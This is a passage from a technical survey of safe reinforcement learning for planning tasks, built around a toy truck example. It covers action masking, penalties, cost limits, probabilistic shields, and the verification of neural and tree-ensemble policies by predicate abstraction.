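A PDDL action usually has more parameters than the agent needs to choose. The truck's sprint has five parameters (three places and two fuel levels), but the current state determines all of them. An agent that had to fill them in would face many combinations, of which at most one works. Silver and Chitnis let the designer mark the parameters that the agent controls, and the program works out the others. For the truck, the agent controls no parameters, so it only chooses between "drive" and "sprint".

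PDDLGym gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, and only reaching the goal ends an episode. A crashed truck would therefore stay where it is, without a penalty, until the step limit. Silver and Chitnis reported no trained policies, but they measured how fast the 20 built-in domains ran (97 to 18,632 steps per second on a laptop) and how hard they were for planning and for learning the action rules. For the learning test, an agent acted at random in 25-step episodes, and a program tried to infer the rules from what happened. The program failed to find rules in a reasonable time on several domains, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

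*pyRDDLGym* (Taitler, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2022) builds environments from RDDL, a language in which each variable has a function for its next value. The step method sorts these functions so that each comes after those it depends on, evaluates them, and checks whether the episode is over. RDDL had no way to end an episode early, so Taitler and colleagues added a block of termination conditions, where the person encoding a task can list its goal and failure formulas. The reset method always returns the same state, so starting from a different state requires a new environment. The 2023 planning competition used pyRDDLGym as the official evaluation system for its reinforcement learning track, according to *Using Experience Classification for Training Non-Markovian Tasks* (2023).

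| | MoGym | PDDLGym | pyRDDLGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model language | JANI | PDDL, some PPDDL | RDDL |
| What the agent sees by default | Global variables | Objects, goal and true facts | All state variables, unless the file declares observations |
| Default rewards | Goal 100, failure −100, other steps 0 | Goal 1, otherwise 0 | As written in the file |
| Inapplicable action by default | Reward of −100 | State stays the same | Warning, then a default value replaces the action |

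### Actions that do not apply

A network with an output for every label can pick an action whose guard fails. At (3, 1, 0), for example, the truck has only one position left and cannot sprint. An environment can mask such actions, let them have no effect, or penalise them.

A mask removes the outputs for inapplicable actions, and the policy picks the action with the highest remaining output. The agent then doesn't have to learn guards that are already in the encoding. The Q-learning update must also mask inapplicable actions when it finds the largest value for the next state. Otherwise it may use the value of an action that the agent can't take there. The drawback is that masking requires evaluating the guards at every step, in use as well as in training. MoGym supports masking by letting a learning program look up which actions apply.

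If an inapplicable action has no effect, the truck can stand still at x = 3 by repeatedly trying to sprint. With a discount factor below 1, this lowers the return, so a well-trained agent avoids it, but a badly trained one may stay there forever. Letting inapplicable actions have no effect can also change which states are safe. If the truck had a third action, Unload, that applied only at x = 4, trying to unload anywhere else would work like the Wait action and make some unsafe states safe. The agent would then train on a different task from the one a prover checks.

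A penalty teaches the agent to avoid inapplicable actions, but only in states similar to those it has visited. A large penalty may also make the agent avoid a useful action when it is unsure whether the guard holds. Momba's default penalty for an inapplicable action is −100, the same as for a failure.

Masking is the best choice for an encoded task because the model is always available. But a mask checks only whether an action is possible. For example, at (2, 1, 0) it permits Drive, which leaves the truck out of fuel one position from the goal.

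### From the reach-avoid property to rewards

A simple way to turn the property into rewards is to give 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise, without discounting. The expected return is then exactly the probability of reaching the goal without failing first, which is 1 for a truck that always drives and 0.81 for one that sprints twice. (For a language model, a program that checks whole plans can supply the reward.)

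Without discounting, however, the agent has no reason to hurry. If the truck had a Wait action, waiting once and then driving would have the same value as driving immediately. The Q-table entries for the two actions would be equal in every state, and an agent that broke the tie in favour of Wait would never leave. Discounting removes the tie, but it also gives the agent a reason to take risks.

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 at the goal and −C for failure, always driving reaches the goal on the fourth step and is worth 0.8³ = 0.512. The value of sprinting twice has three parts:

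- The first sprint crashes with probability 0.1, which contributes −0.1C.
- The second sprint crashes with probability 0.09, and the discount reduces this to −0.072C.
- Both succeed with probability 0.81, which contributes 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648.

| Policy from (0, 4, 0) | Value | Value at C = 0.5 | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive all the way | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0 |
| Sprint, then drive twice | 0.576 − 0.1C | 0.526 | 0.1 |
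| Drive twice, then sprint | 0.576 − 0.064C | 0.544 | 0.1 |
| Sprint twice | 0.648 − 0.172C | 0.562 | 0.19 |

At C = 0.5, the best policy is the most dangerous one, sprinting twice, and it remains best until C reaches 2/3. Between 2/3 and 1, driving twice and then sprinting is best. Driving all the way is the unique best policy only when C exceeds 1. Momba's default rewards of 100 and −100 correspond to C = 1, where driving all the way ties with driving twice and then sprinting.

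The two policies with a single sprint are equally likely to crash, but the one that sprints last has a higher value because its penalty comes later and is discounted more. For the same reason, an agent may prefer to delay a danger that it could avoid altogether.

In a finite task with a safe route to the goal, a large enough penalty does make a safe policy best. The trouble is knowing how large. If a sprint crashes with probability p, the truck needs

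C > (1 − p − γ) / p.

With γ = 0.8, the bound is 1 for p = 0.1, 19 for p = 0.01, and 199,999 for p = one in a million. The encoder must therefore know the crash probability fairly well, although the penalty was meant to rule out crashes whatever their probability. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the bound is negative, so the truck would drive even without a penalty.

A very large penalty also makes learning unstable. With C = 200,000 and a learning rate of 0.1, one crash moves the table entry for Sprint from about 0.8 to about −20,000. Most agents would finish training without crashing and would learn to sprint.

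Large penalties can also stop the agent from attempting the task. A truck that starts with three units of fuel has no safe way to reach the goal. If it can wait, its best policy is to wait forever once the penalty C exceeds 9, even though 90% of attempts would succeed. Turning a safety flag into a penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that the best policy is safe, and raising the penalty can produce a best policy that never reaches the goal.

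### Limits on expected cost

A designer can instead keep safety out of the reward by using a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected return while keeping a separate expected cost below a limit. If each failure adds 1 to the cost and ends the run, the expected cost is the failure probability. The designer can then limit that probability to, for example, 0.1 without searching for a penalty that produces it.

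With γ = 0.8 and a limit of 0.1, a truck that sprints once has a value of 0.576. It can get a higher value by choosing at random, at the start, between sprinting twice and driving all the way. If it sprints twice in 53% of runs, it fails in 0.53 × 0.19 ≈ 0.1 of all runs and has a value of 0.584. This policy meets the limit, but more than half of the runs carry a 19% risk of failure. *RECREG* objects to cost limits in general because they hold only in expectation and cannot guarantee that a failure never occurs. In the truck example, a limit of 0 would give that guarantee, but only if the learning method met it exactly.

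Many methods enforce the limit with a penalty that rises during training while the cost is over the limit and falls while it is under. For the truck, sprinting twice is best when the penalty is below about 0.716, and driving all the way is best when it is above. No fixed penalty makes a one-in-ten risk the unique best choice, so the agent may swing between the two extremes. *RECREG* tests such a method on robot navigation, where it reduced violations less than shields did, and names fluctuating penalties as the likely cause.

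Discounting causes problems here too. A truck that drives twice and then sprints has a failure probability of 0.1, but discounting reduces this to 0.064, which would pass a limit of 0.07.

### How a shield works

Penalties and cost limits act through learning, so the agent is not safe before it has learned, and may not be safe afterward. A truck that picks applicable actions at random from the start crashes in 11% of runs, or about 110 times in the first thousand episodes. These crashes only waste time in a simulator, but they would destroy trucks on a real road.

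A shield takes dangerous actions away before the agent can choose them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, combined a rule in temporal logic with an abstract model of the environment to form a game. The agent chooses actions and the environment chooses outcomes, and solving the game shows which actions could let the environment force a violation. For a task with a failure formula, the method has four steps:

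1. Compute the unsafe states from the model.
2. Mark an action as dangerous in a state if any of its outcomes is unsafe.
3. Block the marked actions.
4. Let the agent learn to choose among the others.

A probabilistic shield replaces the first two steps with a number. For each action it computes the failure probability if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. This is the average of the lowest failure probabilities of the states that can follow. The truck's values are:

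| State | Drive | Sprint |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.1 |
| (3, 1, 0) | 0 | Not applicable |
| (0, 3, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |

With four units of fuel, a shield that allows no risk blocks every sprint. Drive is the only action left in each state, so the truck is safe from its first episode and reaches the goal whatever the penalty is, but the agent has nothing to learn. In larger tasks, several safe actions usually remain, and the agent learns from the reward which one to choose.

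With three units of fuel, the same shield blocks both actions at the start, and the truck cannot move. A probabilistic shield with a threshold of 0.15 permits both. If the truck drives twice, it reaches (2, 1, 0), where the shield blocks Drive and permits Sprint. This matches what a careful driver would do. But if the truck sprints first and reaches (2, 2, 0), the shield also permits a second sprint, even though driving from there carries no risk. The total failure probability over the two sprints is 0.19, which is above the threshold.

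The threshold applies to each decision separately and does not account for risks the agent has already taken. One remedy is a shield that compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action. At (2, 2, 0), Drive has a risk of 0, so this shield blocks Sprint, and every permitted route from (0, 3, 0) has a failure probability of exactly 0.1.

*RECREG* describes another remedy, a risk budget for the whole run. The simplest version divides the budget equally among the steps. If the truck may fail in 20% of runs and a run has at most four steps, each decision may carry a risk of 0.05. This forbids every sprint, which carries a risk of 0.1, although two sprints would stay within the 20%. A less restrictive version subtracts only the risk just taken and divides the rest by the probability of surviving it, because the agent needs the remaining budget only if it survives. After one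 sprint, the truck has (0.2 − 0.1) / 0.9 ≈ 0.11 left, enough for a second sprint. With a starting budget of 0.15, it would have 0.056 left and would have to drive.

### Overriding the agent and following rules about the past

Some shields let the agent propose any action and replace the dangerous ones. *RECREG* trains two policies, a task policy to maximize reward and a backup policy to minimize the probability of a violation. If the task policy proposes an action that is too risky, the backup policy acts instead. The backup policy receives the same penalty for a violation however late it occurs, so delaying a violation does not reduce the penalty.

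The learning rule must account for the replacement. Suppose the agent proposes Sprint, the shield substitutes Drive and the truck reaches the goal. If the program credits the reward to Sprint, the agent keeps proposing it and relying on the shield to intervene. *RECREG* instead sets the value of each rejected action to 0 and credits the reward to the action the truck carried out. This works only if rewards are never negative. With a reward of −1 per step, every permitted action would soon have a lower value than the rejected ones.

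The same problem arises if someone removes the shield after training. An agent that has never been allowed to sprint has no experience of crashing, and its estimate for Sprint may still be the initial value. The shield should therefore stay on when the policy is used.

For rules about the order of events, *RECREG* adds the automaton's variable to the state and computes risks for the combined model. Under the farm rule, the shield can therefore block Drive at (2, 2, 0) only for a truck that has already stopped at location 1.

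The extra variable slows learning. One rule in the *RECREG* tests needs an automaton with 22 states, so the agent has 22 times as many states to learn about. To compensate, the program works out what each move between cells would have meant in every automaton state and updates all the corresponding entries. Without this, the backup policy learned more slowly and the agent was less safe.

### Shields built from recorded data

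A probabilistic shield needs probabilities, which the encoder may not know. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) estimate them from a fixed set of recorded runs, assuming that the possible transitions and the failure states are known. They give each estimate an interval, which is wider when there are fewer observations, and the shield uses the worst values within these intervals. The result is safe with high probability because the true values are likely to lie within the intervals.

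For the truck, suppose the data suggest that 10% of sprints crash. The truck has 40 transitions. If all intervals together are to be right with 90% confidence, each has a margin of

√( ln(2 / 0.0025) / 2N ),

where N is the number of recorded attempts. After 100 sprints from a state, the margin is 0.18 and the crash probability could be as high as 0.28. After 10,000 it could be at most 0.12. A shield with a threshold of 0.2 would therefore block the sprint on the smaller set of data and permit it on the larger one.

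Galesloot and colleagues tested the shield with two methods that improve on the policy that collected the data. They used four benchmarks and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The largest benchmark was a Pacman maze with 118,000 states and two ghosts that move at random. There, the average of the ten worst results with the shield was better than the average of all results without it, for every amount of data. With plenty of data, the shielded and unshielded methods generally performed similarly.

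The drawbacks were the same as in the truck calculation. On a frozen-lake task with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. In some benchmarks, more data made the shielded version of the original policy worse, because the intervals narrowed and the shield then permitted riskier actions under the same threshold.

### Comparing penalties, cost limits and shields

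*RECREG* compares all these approaches on small tasks, each with a required probability of obeying a safety rule. The shield has three versions. One uses the exact transition probabilities, one estimates them from experience, and one estimates the risk of each action directly, without a model. The table gives the average return and the probability of obeying the rule on three tasks. For the learned shields and the other methods, these are averages over the last 100 training episodes of ten runs.

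| Method | Bridge Crossing (required: 0.95) | Media Streaming (required: 0.96) | Mini Pacman (required: 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.30, safe 0.37 | −0.02, safe 0.00 | 0.99, safe 0.40 |
| Q-learning with a penalty | 1.00, safe 1.00 | −22.3, safe 0.98 | 0.93, safe 0.88 |
| Cost limit (CPO) | 0.00, safe 0.98 | −23.2, safe 0.96 | 0.49, safe 0.97 |
| Shield, no model | 1.00, safe 1.00 | −21.7, safe 0.96 | 0.91, safe 0.89 |
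| Shield, estimated model | 1.00, safe 1.00 | −22.9, safe 0.99 | 0.06, safe 0.98 |
| Shield, exact model | 1.00, safe 1.00 | −21.4, safe 0.95 | 1.00, safe 1.00 |

Reward and safety can conflict sharply. In Media Streaming, plain Q-learning had by far the best return but broke the safety rule in every episode. Adding a penalty worked as well as a shield on Bridge Crossing but fell short on Mini Pacman, and it requires tuning the penalty for each task. CPO, a method that limits expected cost, was fairly safe on Bridge Crossing but earned no reward.

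The shield with the exact model was the only one of these methods to meet the requirement on Mini Pacman, and it also had the best return. Its 0.951 on Media Streaming is slightly under the required 0.96, but within the margin of error. The shield without a model was hardly safer than the penalty. Each of the two learned shields in *RECREG* fell short of the requirement on average in four of the nine tasks, although *RECREG* describes them as meeting it in almost all cases. The advantage of shields in these results comes largely from having a correct model, which an encoded planning task provides.

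### Objections to shields

Galesloot and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume a complete model of everything relevant to safety. A task that someone has already encoded has a model, but that model may be wrong. If there is no model, a program can learn one, as in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). However, formal guarantees for learned models can require a great deal of data. For the truck, the bound in *RECREG* requires about 13.5 million attempts at each action in each state, for an error of 0.01 over four steps with 95% confidence. Far fewer attempts would be enough in practice, but they would not provide that guarantee. The agent would also have to crash many times during those attempts.

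The number of states is a harder problem, because computing the risk of every action means visiting every state. The Pacman maze has 118,000 states, while most of the benchmarks that Putrich and colleagues use have 10^8 or more. One answer is to leave out everything that doesn't affect safety. For example, the 26 independent trucks need only a 50-state shield each, or 1,300 states in all. This stops working if the trucks can collide.

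Another approach is to look a limited number of steps ahead from the current state. For video games, *RECREG* trains a neural network to predict what happens next. Before each action, it simulates 512 possible futures of 30 or 50 steps and counts the violations. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The shield cut violations from about 18 to 2.5 per 10,000 without lowering the score, but training took about twice as long. This version gives a guarantee only if the network's predictions are accurate, and it can miss dangers beyond the last simulated step.

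Shields can also be too restrictive. A threshold lets the agent take small risks, but someone has to choose it, and Galesloot and colleagues had difficulty finding one that suited both small and large datasets. Restricting the agent can also greatly reduce its reward. On one robot-navigation task, the *RECREG* shield reduced the violation rate from 0.19 to 0.02, but it also reduced the average return from 20.6 to 7.9. A method with an adjustable penalty had a return of 12.7 and a violation rate of 0.03, which some designers would prefer.

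## Proving that a trained policy is safe

A shield needs a risk estimate for every action and has to stay on for as long as the policy is in use. The alternative is to prove that the trained policy, left unchanged, is safe without a shield. The proof has to rule out every run that leads from a start state to a failure state without first reaching a goal state.

Successful sample runs do not prove that a trained policy is safe, and a high return is only weak evidence of safety. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) studied decision trees that balance a pole on a cart. They could not prove that any policy with a near-maximal return was safe for 200 steps, and for one such policy the proof covered only 27 steps. They also retrain policies on the failures that their proof program finds.

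### Single decisions and long runs

Most programs that analyse neural networks check one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the program checks whether any of those inputs produces a forbidden output. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead, even if its sensors are slightly off. This check is already NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, and every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case.

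Checking a single decision does not show whether the policy ever reaches the state where it makes that decision. For example, "Always drive" makes a fatal choice at (2, 1, 0), where one more Drive empties the tank. A truck that starts at (0, 4, 0) never reaches that state, so checking only that decision would wrongly reject a safe policy. The state does matter for a truck that starts with three units of fuel, which reaches it after two Drives that look harmless.

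Checking single steps is enough if the prover has a suitable set of states. The set must contain every start state and no failure state, and no step of the policy may lead out of it, except from a goal state, where the run is over. Logicians call such a set an inductive invariant. For "always drive", the 15 states with c = 0 and x + f ≥ 4 will do:

- The start state belongs to the set, because 0 + 4 = 4.
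- No failure state belongs to it, because an intact truck with an empty tank would have to be at x = 4.
- Drive raises x by 1, lowers f by 1 and leaves c alone, so it never leads out.

This argument covers runs of any length, but the condition is hard to find when the task has 10^15 states and the policy is a neural network.

Bounded model checking avoids the search for an invariant by unrolling the run into a single formula. To look for a failure within L steps, a program writes a formula with L + 1 copies of the state variables and L copies of the policy, and passes it to a solver. The neural policies in the main experiments below have two hidden layers of up to 64 ReLU units each, so one copy has up to 128 units, each of which is either active or outputs zero. Ten steps need up to 1,280 units, which have up to 2^1,280 combinations of active and inactive states. Solvers can rule out most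 combinations without trying them, but the solving time still tends to grow prohibitively with L.

Finding no failure within L steps also doesn't rule out a failure at step L + 1. The truck is an exception because its fuel limits every run to four steps, but a robot arm that stacks blocks has no such limit.

### Grouping states by predicates

Policy predicate abstraction, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann presented in 2022, needs only one copy of the network at a time. A predicate is a condition on the state variables, such as c = 0. States that agree on every predicate form a group, called an abstract state. The predicates c = 0 and x + f ≥ 4 sort the truck's 50 states into four groups:

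| Group | States | Failure states among them |
|---|---|---|
| c = 0, x + f ≥ 4 | 15 | 0 |
| c = 0, x + f ≤ 3 | 10 | 4 |
| c = 1, x + f ≥ 4 | 15 | 15 |
| c = 1, x + f ≤ 3 | 10 | 10 |

An arrow labelled l leads from group A to group A′ if, for at least one state s in A, the policy chooses l, so π(s) = l, and an operator with label l applies in s and turns it into a state in A′. A group is a start group if it contains a start state, and a failure group if it contains a failure state.

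Every real run of the policy has a matching run through the groups of states, so the policy is safe if no run through the groups leads from a start group to a failure group. If such a run exists, the policy may still be safe, because a run through the groups can enter a group at one state and leave it from another.

Under "always drive", the start group is the first row of the table, and its only arrow is a Drive back to the same group. The group contains no failure states, so the policy is safe. Classical predicate abstraction would follow every possible action. It would include an arrow for the failed sprint, from the first group to a group with c = 1, so it could not prove the policy safe.

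The predicates have to be fine enough to avoid spurious failures. With c = 0 as the only predicate, there are two groups. The group c = 0 contains both the start state and four states in which the truck has run out of fuel, such as (2, 0, 0). It therefore counts as both a start group and a failure group, so the abstraction shows a failure after zero steps. This failure is spurious because no real run corresponds to it.

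### One query for each arrow

The prover uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver to decide whether an arrow exists. The solver looks for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that there are none.

Take a policy that sprints at x = 2 and drives everywhere else. A small network can represent it by always giving Drive a score of 1 and giving Sprint the score

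2·ReLU(x − 1) − 4·ReLU(x − 2) + 2·ReLU(x − 3),

which is 2 at x = 2 and 0 at every other position. To find out whether a failed sprint can lead from the start group to the group with c = 1 and x + f ≤ 3, the prover combines five conditions, with a prime marking each new value:

- Start group: x + f ≥ 4 and c = 0
- Guard: x ≤ 2, f ≥ 1 and c = 0
- Update: x′ = x, f′ = f − 1 and c′ = 1
- Target group: x′ + f′ ≤ 3 and c′ = 1
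- Policy: the score of Sprint is higher than the score of Drive

The only solution is x = 2 and f = 2, so the arrow exists, and (2, 2, 0) is its witness. Under "always drive", the last condition can never hold, so the arrow does not exist.

The policy condition takes by far the most computation to check, because each ReLU unit adds a choice between two cases. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann therefore first try tests that need less computation. One leaves out the network and checks whether the transition is possible at all. Another leaves out the operator and checks whether the policy chooses the label anywhere in the group. If "always drive" never chooses Sprint in a group, this test removes every Sprint arrow leaving that group.

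They also let the integer variables take fractional values, which lets them use Marabou, a solver built for ReLU networks. If there is no solution even with fractions, there is none with integers. Suppose a network preferred Sprint only when x is strictly between 1 and 2. Marabou might return x = 1.5, where no truck can be. The prover then reruns the test, once with x ≤ 1 and once with x ≥ 2. Neither run finds a solution, so the network never chooses Sprint in a real state. Without such shortcuts, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann found the method impractical.

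### Refining the groups

In the 2022 version, people had to supply the predicates by hand. Too few predicates make the groups large and each query slow, while too many produce a huge number of groups, up to 2^n for n predicates. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann got good running times only in a narrow range between these extremes.

Vinzent and colleagues automated the choice in 2023 with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard technique from model checking. The loop has four steps:

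1. Build the groups and arrows for the current predicates, beginning with none.
2. If no run through the groups leads from start to failure, report that the policy is safe.
3. Otherwise, take one such run and try to reproduce it with real states and the policy's real choices. If this works, report that the policy is unsafe.
4. If it does not work, add predicates that address the reason, and go back to step 1.

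When the real transitions are the reason, as they often are, the prover takes the condition that the real run did not meet and works out what would have to be true one step earlier, two steps earlier, and so on back to the start. This is the condition's weakest precondition, and the prover computes it by substitution. For example, the truck is out of fuel short of the goal if f = 0 and x ≤ 3. For this to be true after a Drive, f − 1 = 0 and x + 1 ≤ 3 must be true before it, which simplifies to f = 1 and x ≤ 2.

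For "always drive", with c = 0 as the first predicate, the loop runs like this:

| Round | Run through the groups to a failure | Predicate that the prover adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No steps | f = 0 and x ≤ 3 |
| 2 | Drive | f = 1 and x ≤ 2 |
| 3 | Drive, Drive | f = 2 and x ≤ 1 |
| 4 | Drive, Drive, Drive | f = 3 and x ≤ 0 |
| 5 | None | None |

After the fourth round, the start group contains the intact trucks for which none of the four new conditions holds. These are exactly the 15 states with x + f ≥ 4, so the loop has found the invariant without anyone suggesting it. (The program that Vinzent and colleagues wrote breaks such conditions into single comparisons, which makes the groups finer.)

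### When the policy's choice makes a failure spurious

A run can also be spurious because the policy would have chosen a different action, even if every transition in it is possible. This cannot happen in classical predicate abstraction, which has no policy.

For example, with the truck that sprints at x = 2, the predicates c = 0 and x + f ≥ 4 produce an arrow from the start group straight to a crash, representing a failed sprint. A truck at (0, 4, 0) could sprint and crash, but under this policy it drives instead. The arrow exists only because of its witness, (2, 2, 0), which is in the same group.

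Ideally, the new predicates would describe the boundary between states where the network chooses Sprint and states where it does not. Nobody has a practical way to compute that boundary exactly, so Vinzent and colleagues propose two approximations. Witness splitting compares the state the run reached with the witness and adds a predicate for each variable that differs. For (0, 4, 0) and (2, 2, 0), these are x < 2 and f > 2. Concretization exclusion ignores the witness and separates the reached state from all others. For (0, 4, 0), the predicates are x ≥ 1, f ≤ 3 and c ≥ 1, because the remaining comparisons lie outside the variables' ranges.

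With witness splitting, the truck needs three rounds:

| Round | Run through the groups to a crash | Check against the real policy | New predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sprint | It drives at (0, 4, 0) | x < 2, f > 2 |
| 2 | Drive, Sprint | It drives at (1, 3, 0) | x < 1, f > 3 |
| 3 | Drive, Drive, Sprint | It makes all three choices | None |

In the second round, comparing (1, 3, 0) with (2, 2, 0) gives x < 2 and f > 2 again. The new predicates are the conditions that must hold before a Drive action for these two to hold after it. The third run is a real counterexample: (0, 4, 0), (1, 3, 0), (2, 2, 0), (2, 1, 1).

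### Why the loop terminates

Each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group. A task with N states can have at most N non-empty groups, so the loop can make at most N − 1 refinements, which is 49 for the truck. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop always ends with a correct verdict, either a real failing run or a set of predicates under which no failure group is reachable.

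The proof must account for a shortcut in the third step. The prover tries to reproduce a suspicious run with only one sequence of real states. If the policy departs from that sequence, the same operators might still lead to a failure from a different start state. Ruling this out would take a formula with one copy of the network per step, which the method is meant to avoid. The shortcut is harmless because the groups never lose a real run, so any failing run is still there in later rounds and the loop cannot report that the policy is safe.

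The bound on refinements is finite, but it can be too large to guarantee that the method finishes quickly. For a task with 10^15 states, the bound is almost 10^15. In practice, the method succeeds when a few dozen predicates are enough.

### Results for 27 neural policies

In 2023, Vinzent and colleagues tested the loop on 27 neural policies for three kinds of task: stacking blocks without putting too many on the table, sliding numbered tiles without entering forbidden arrangements, and carrying packages over a bridge with limited capacity. The networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units each. With a limit of 12 hours and 4 GB of memory per policy, the best version of the loop proved 14 policies safe, found 6 unsafe and left 7 undecided.

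Proofs usually took longer for larger networks. For one four-block task, the proof took about 6 minutes with layers of 16 units, 10 minutes with 32 and 7 hours with 64. The longest successful proof, for a sliding-tile puzzle, needed 128 predicates and nearly the full 12 hours.

For comparison, Vinzent and colleagues translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and ran six of its methods. Five of these can prove safety in principle, but none did so for any of the 27 policies. nuXmv did find failures in all six unsafe policies, and on three of them it was at least 10 times faster than the loop. All six failing runs were one to four steps long, which suits methods that unroll a run from the start. The results favour the loop for proving safety but not necessarily for finding mistakes.

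Witness splitting decided three more policies than concretization exclusion but was often slower on the easier tasks. The order of the search mattered more. Each round needs only one failing run through the groups, so the prover can first explore the groups whose predicates are most similar to those of a failure. It decided 20 policies with this guidance, compared with 13 without it.

### Choosing better predicates

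Witness splitting adds predicates for variables that may not affect the policy's choice. For the truck that sprints at x = 2, it adds f > 2, although the policy does not use the fuel level. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues try to leave such variables out in a follow-up from the same year, *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*. Their method starts at the witness, shifts some variables towards the other state and uses a solver to check whether the decision can change. At (2, 2, 0), raising the fuel to 4 never changes the decision, so only x < 2 remains.

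The experiments did not show a clear benefit. The researchers ran seven versions of predicate selection on 18 of the earlier policies, ten times each with different random choices. On nine of the policies, all seven versions had average running times of the same order of magnitude, including one that picked variables and split points at random. The selective method added fewer predicates when a policy's choice was at fault, but the loop then added more for other reasons, so the totals were similar. Running times also varied widely between repetitions of the same experiment, so small differences in the other studies, which mostly report one run per policy, may be due to chance.

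### Policies restricted to applicable actions

The policies in the 2023 experiments could choose any action, including one whose guard does not hold, and doing so ended the run. A policy can then be safe merely because it gets stuck. Suppose the truck drives to x = 3 and then chooses Sprint, which needs x ≤ 2. The truck stops at (3, 1, 0), so it never fails, but it never delivers anything either.

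A mask prevents a policy from choosing inapplicable actions. In *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent and Hoffmann (2024) extended the proof method to policies with such a mask. They also made runs end at goal states, as in a reach-avoid property, so a failure after the goal no longer counted against a policy.

The mask complicates the solver query. The policy can now choose Drive even when Sprint has a higher score, provided Sprint does not apply. Sprint is inapplicable only if each of its two operators has a false condition in its guard. With three conditions in each guard, a direct translation lists 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. An action with ten such operators would have 3^10 = 59,049. Vinzent and Hoffmann instead write a separate condition for each operator, so the formula grows with the sum of the guard sizes instead of their product. They also delete cases that the group's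 predicates already determine. On the smallest task, these and related changes reduced the time from 8,550 seconds to 17.

With the mask applied to the 27 policies from 2023, and the same limits on time and memory, the prover found 8 safe and 10 unsafe, and left 9 undecided. Two of the sliding-tile policies that had passed in 2023 now failed. The mask changes a policy's behaviour only where the policy would otherwise choose an inapplicable action, so these two must have avoided failure by getting stuck. A proof of safety should therefore state what happens when the policy chooses an inapplicable action.

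### Tree ensembles

The proof method works for any kind of policy, not only neural networks, provided that a solver can answer the query for a single arrow. Researchers can therefore choose a kind of policy that makes the queries easy to answer.

A policy can be an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree compares variables with fixed thresholds, such as x < 2, until it reaches a leaf with a score for each action. The ensemble adds the trees' scores and picks the action with the highest total. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli et al., 2024) trains such ensembles to imitate neural policies and verifies them with Veritas, a solver made for trees.

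Veritas accepts only limits on single variables, so the researchers encode conditions such as x + f ≥ 4 as extra trees. For the truck, ten of the 25 combinations of position and fuel violate this condition. For each of the ten, the researchers add a small tree that subtracts a large penalty from the score of the action in question, so that this action cannot have the highest score there. Listing all violations becomes impractical for conditions with many variables, but most conditions in these tasks have only a few.

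In these experiments, the ensembles were usually orders of magnitude faster to verify than their neural teachers and performed about as well. This result depended on Veritas, because general-purpose solvers were slower on all but the smallest tasks. The comparison with nuXmv was more even than it had been for neural networks. Each program solved tasks that the other could not, although nuXmv's own version of predicate abstraction solved none.

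### Formula networks

In 2026, Putrich and colleagues tried another kind of policy, called a formula network. Its first layer turns the state into true-or-false inputs. Each unit in the next layer is an "and" or an "or" of some of these inputs, and a final layer scores each action with a weighted sum of the results. The researchers trained these networks to imitate neural teachers either by classification, which copies only the action the teacher chooses, or by regression, which copies the teacher's scores for all actions.

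The inputs were either one-hot vectors or conditions from the model's guards and formulas. A unit that represents x ≤ 2 has to combine the one-hot inputs for x = 0, x = 1 and x = 2. With inputs from the model, x ≤ 2 is a single input, because it appears in the guard of Sprint. Putrich and colleagues report that the rules shrank about fivefold on average, but the averages in their results table are closer to eightfold, from 47 conditions per rule to 6 with classification and from 65 to 8 with regression. Smaller rules make the queries easier, and the number of undecided tasks fell from 19 to 14 with classification and from 21 to 10 with regression.

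The study covers 26 benchmarks, with a limit of 24 hours for each proof. These are the results for the teachers and for the formula networks with inputs from the model:

| Policy | Safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Average runs reaching the goal | Average runs failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural teachers | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% | 6% |
| Formula networks, classification | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% | 5% |
| Formula networks, regression | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% | 12% |

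The prover produced a result of safe or unsafe for 5 teachers, 12 formula networks trained by classification and 16 trained by regression. Some proofs became much faster, including one that went from 22,528 seconds to 43. In one package-delivery task, the formula network was safe although its teacher was not.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the formula networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained them with six combinations of width and learning rate for each benchmark and counted only the best verdict, whereas each teacher got a single verdict. Even so, most of the additional verdicts were "unsafe". The formula networks yielded no more proofs of safety than the teachers, and those trained by classification yielded fewer.

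### Search with decision diagrams

Besides grouping states, another way to handle many of them at once is to use a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests the bits of a state one after another and ends in "true" or "false". Because identical parts of the graph appear only once, a small diagram can represent a very large set of states. The truck's states need seven bits: three for the position, three for the fuel and one for the crash flag.

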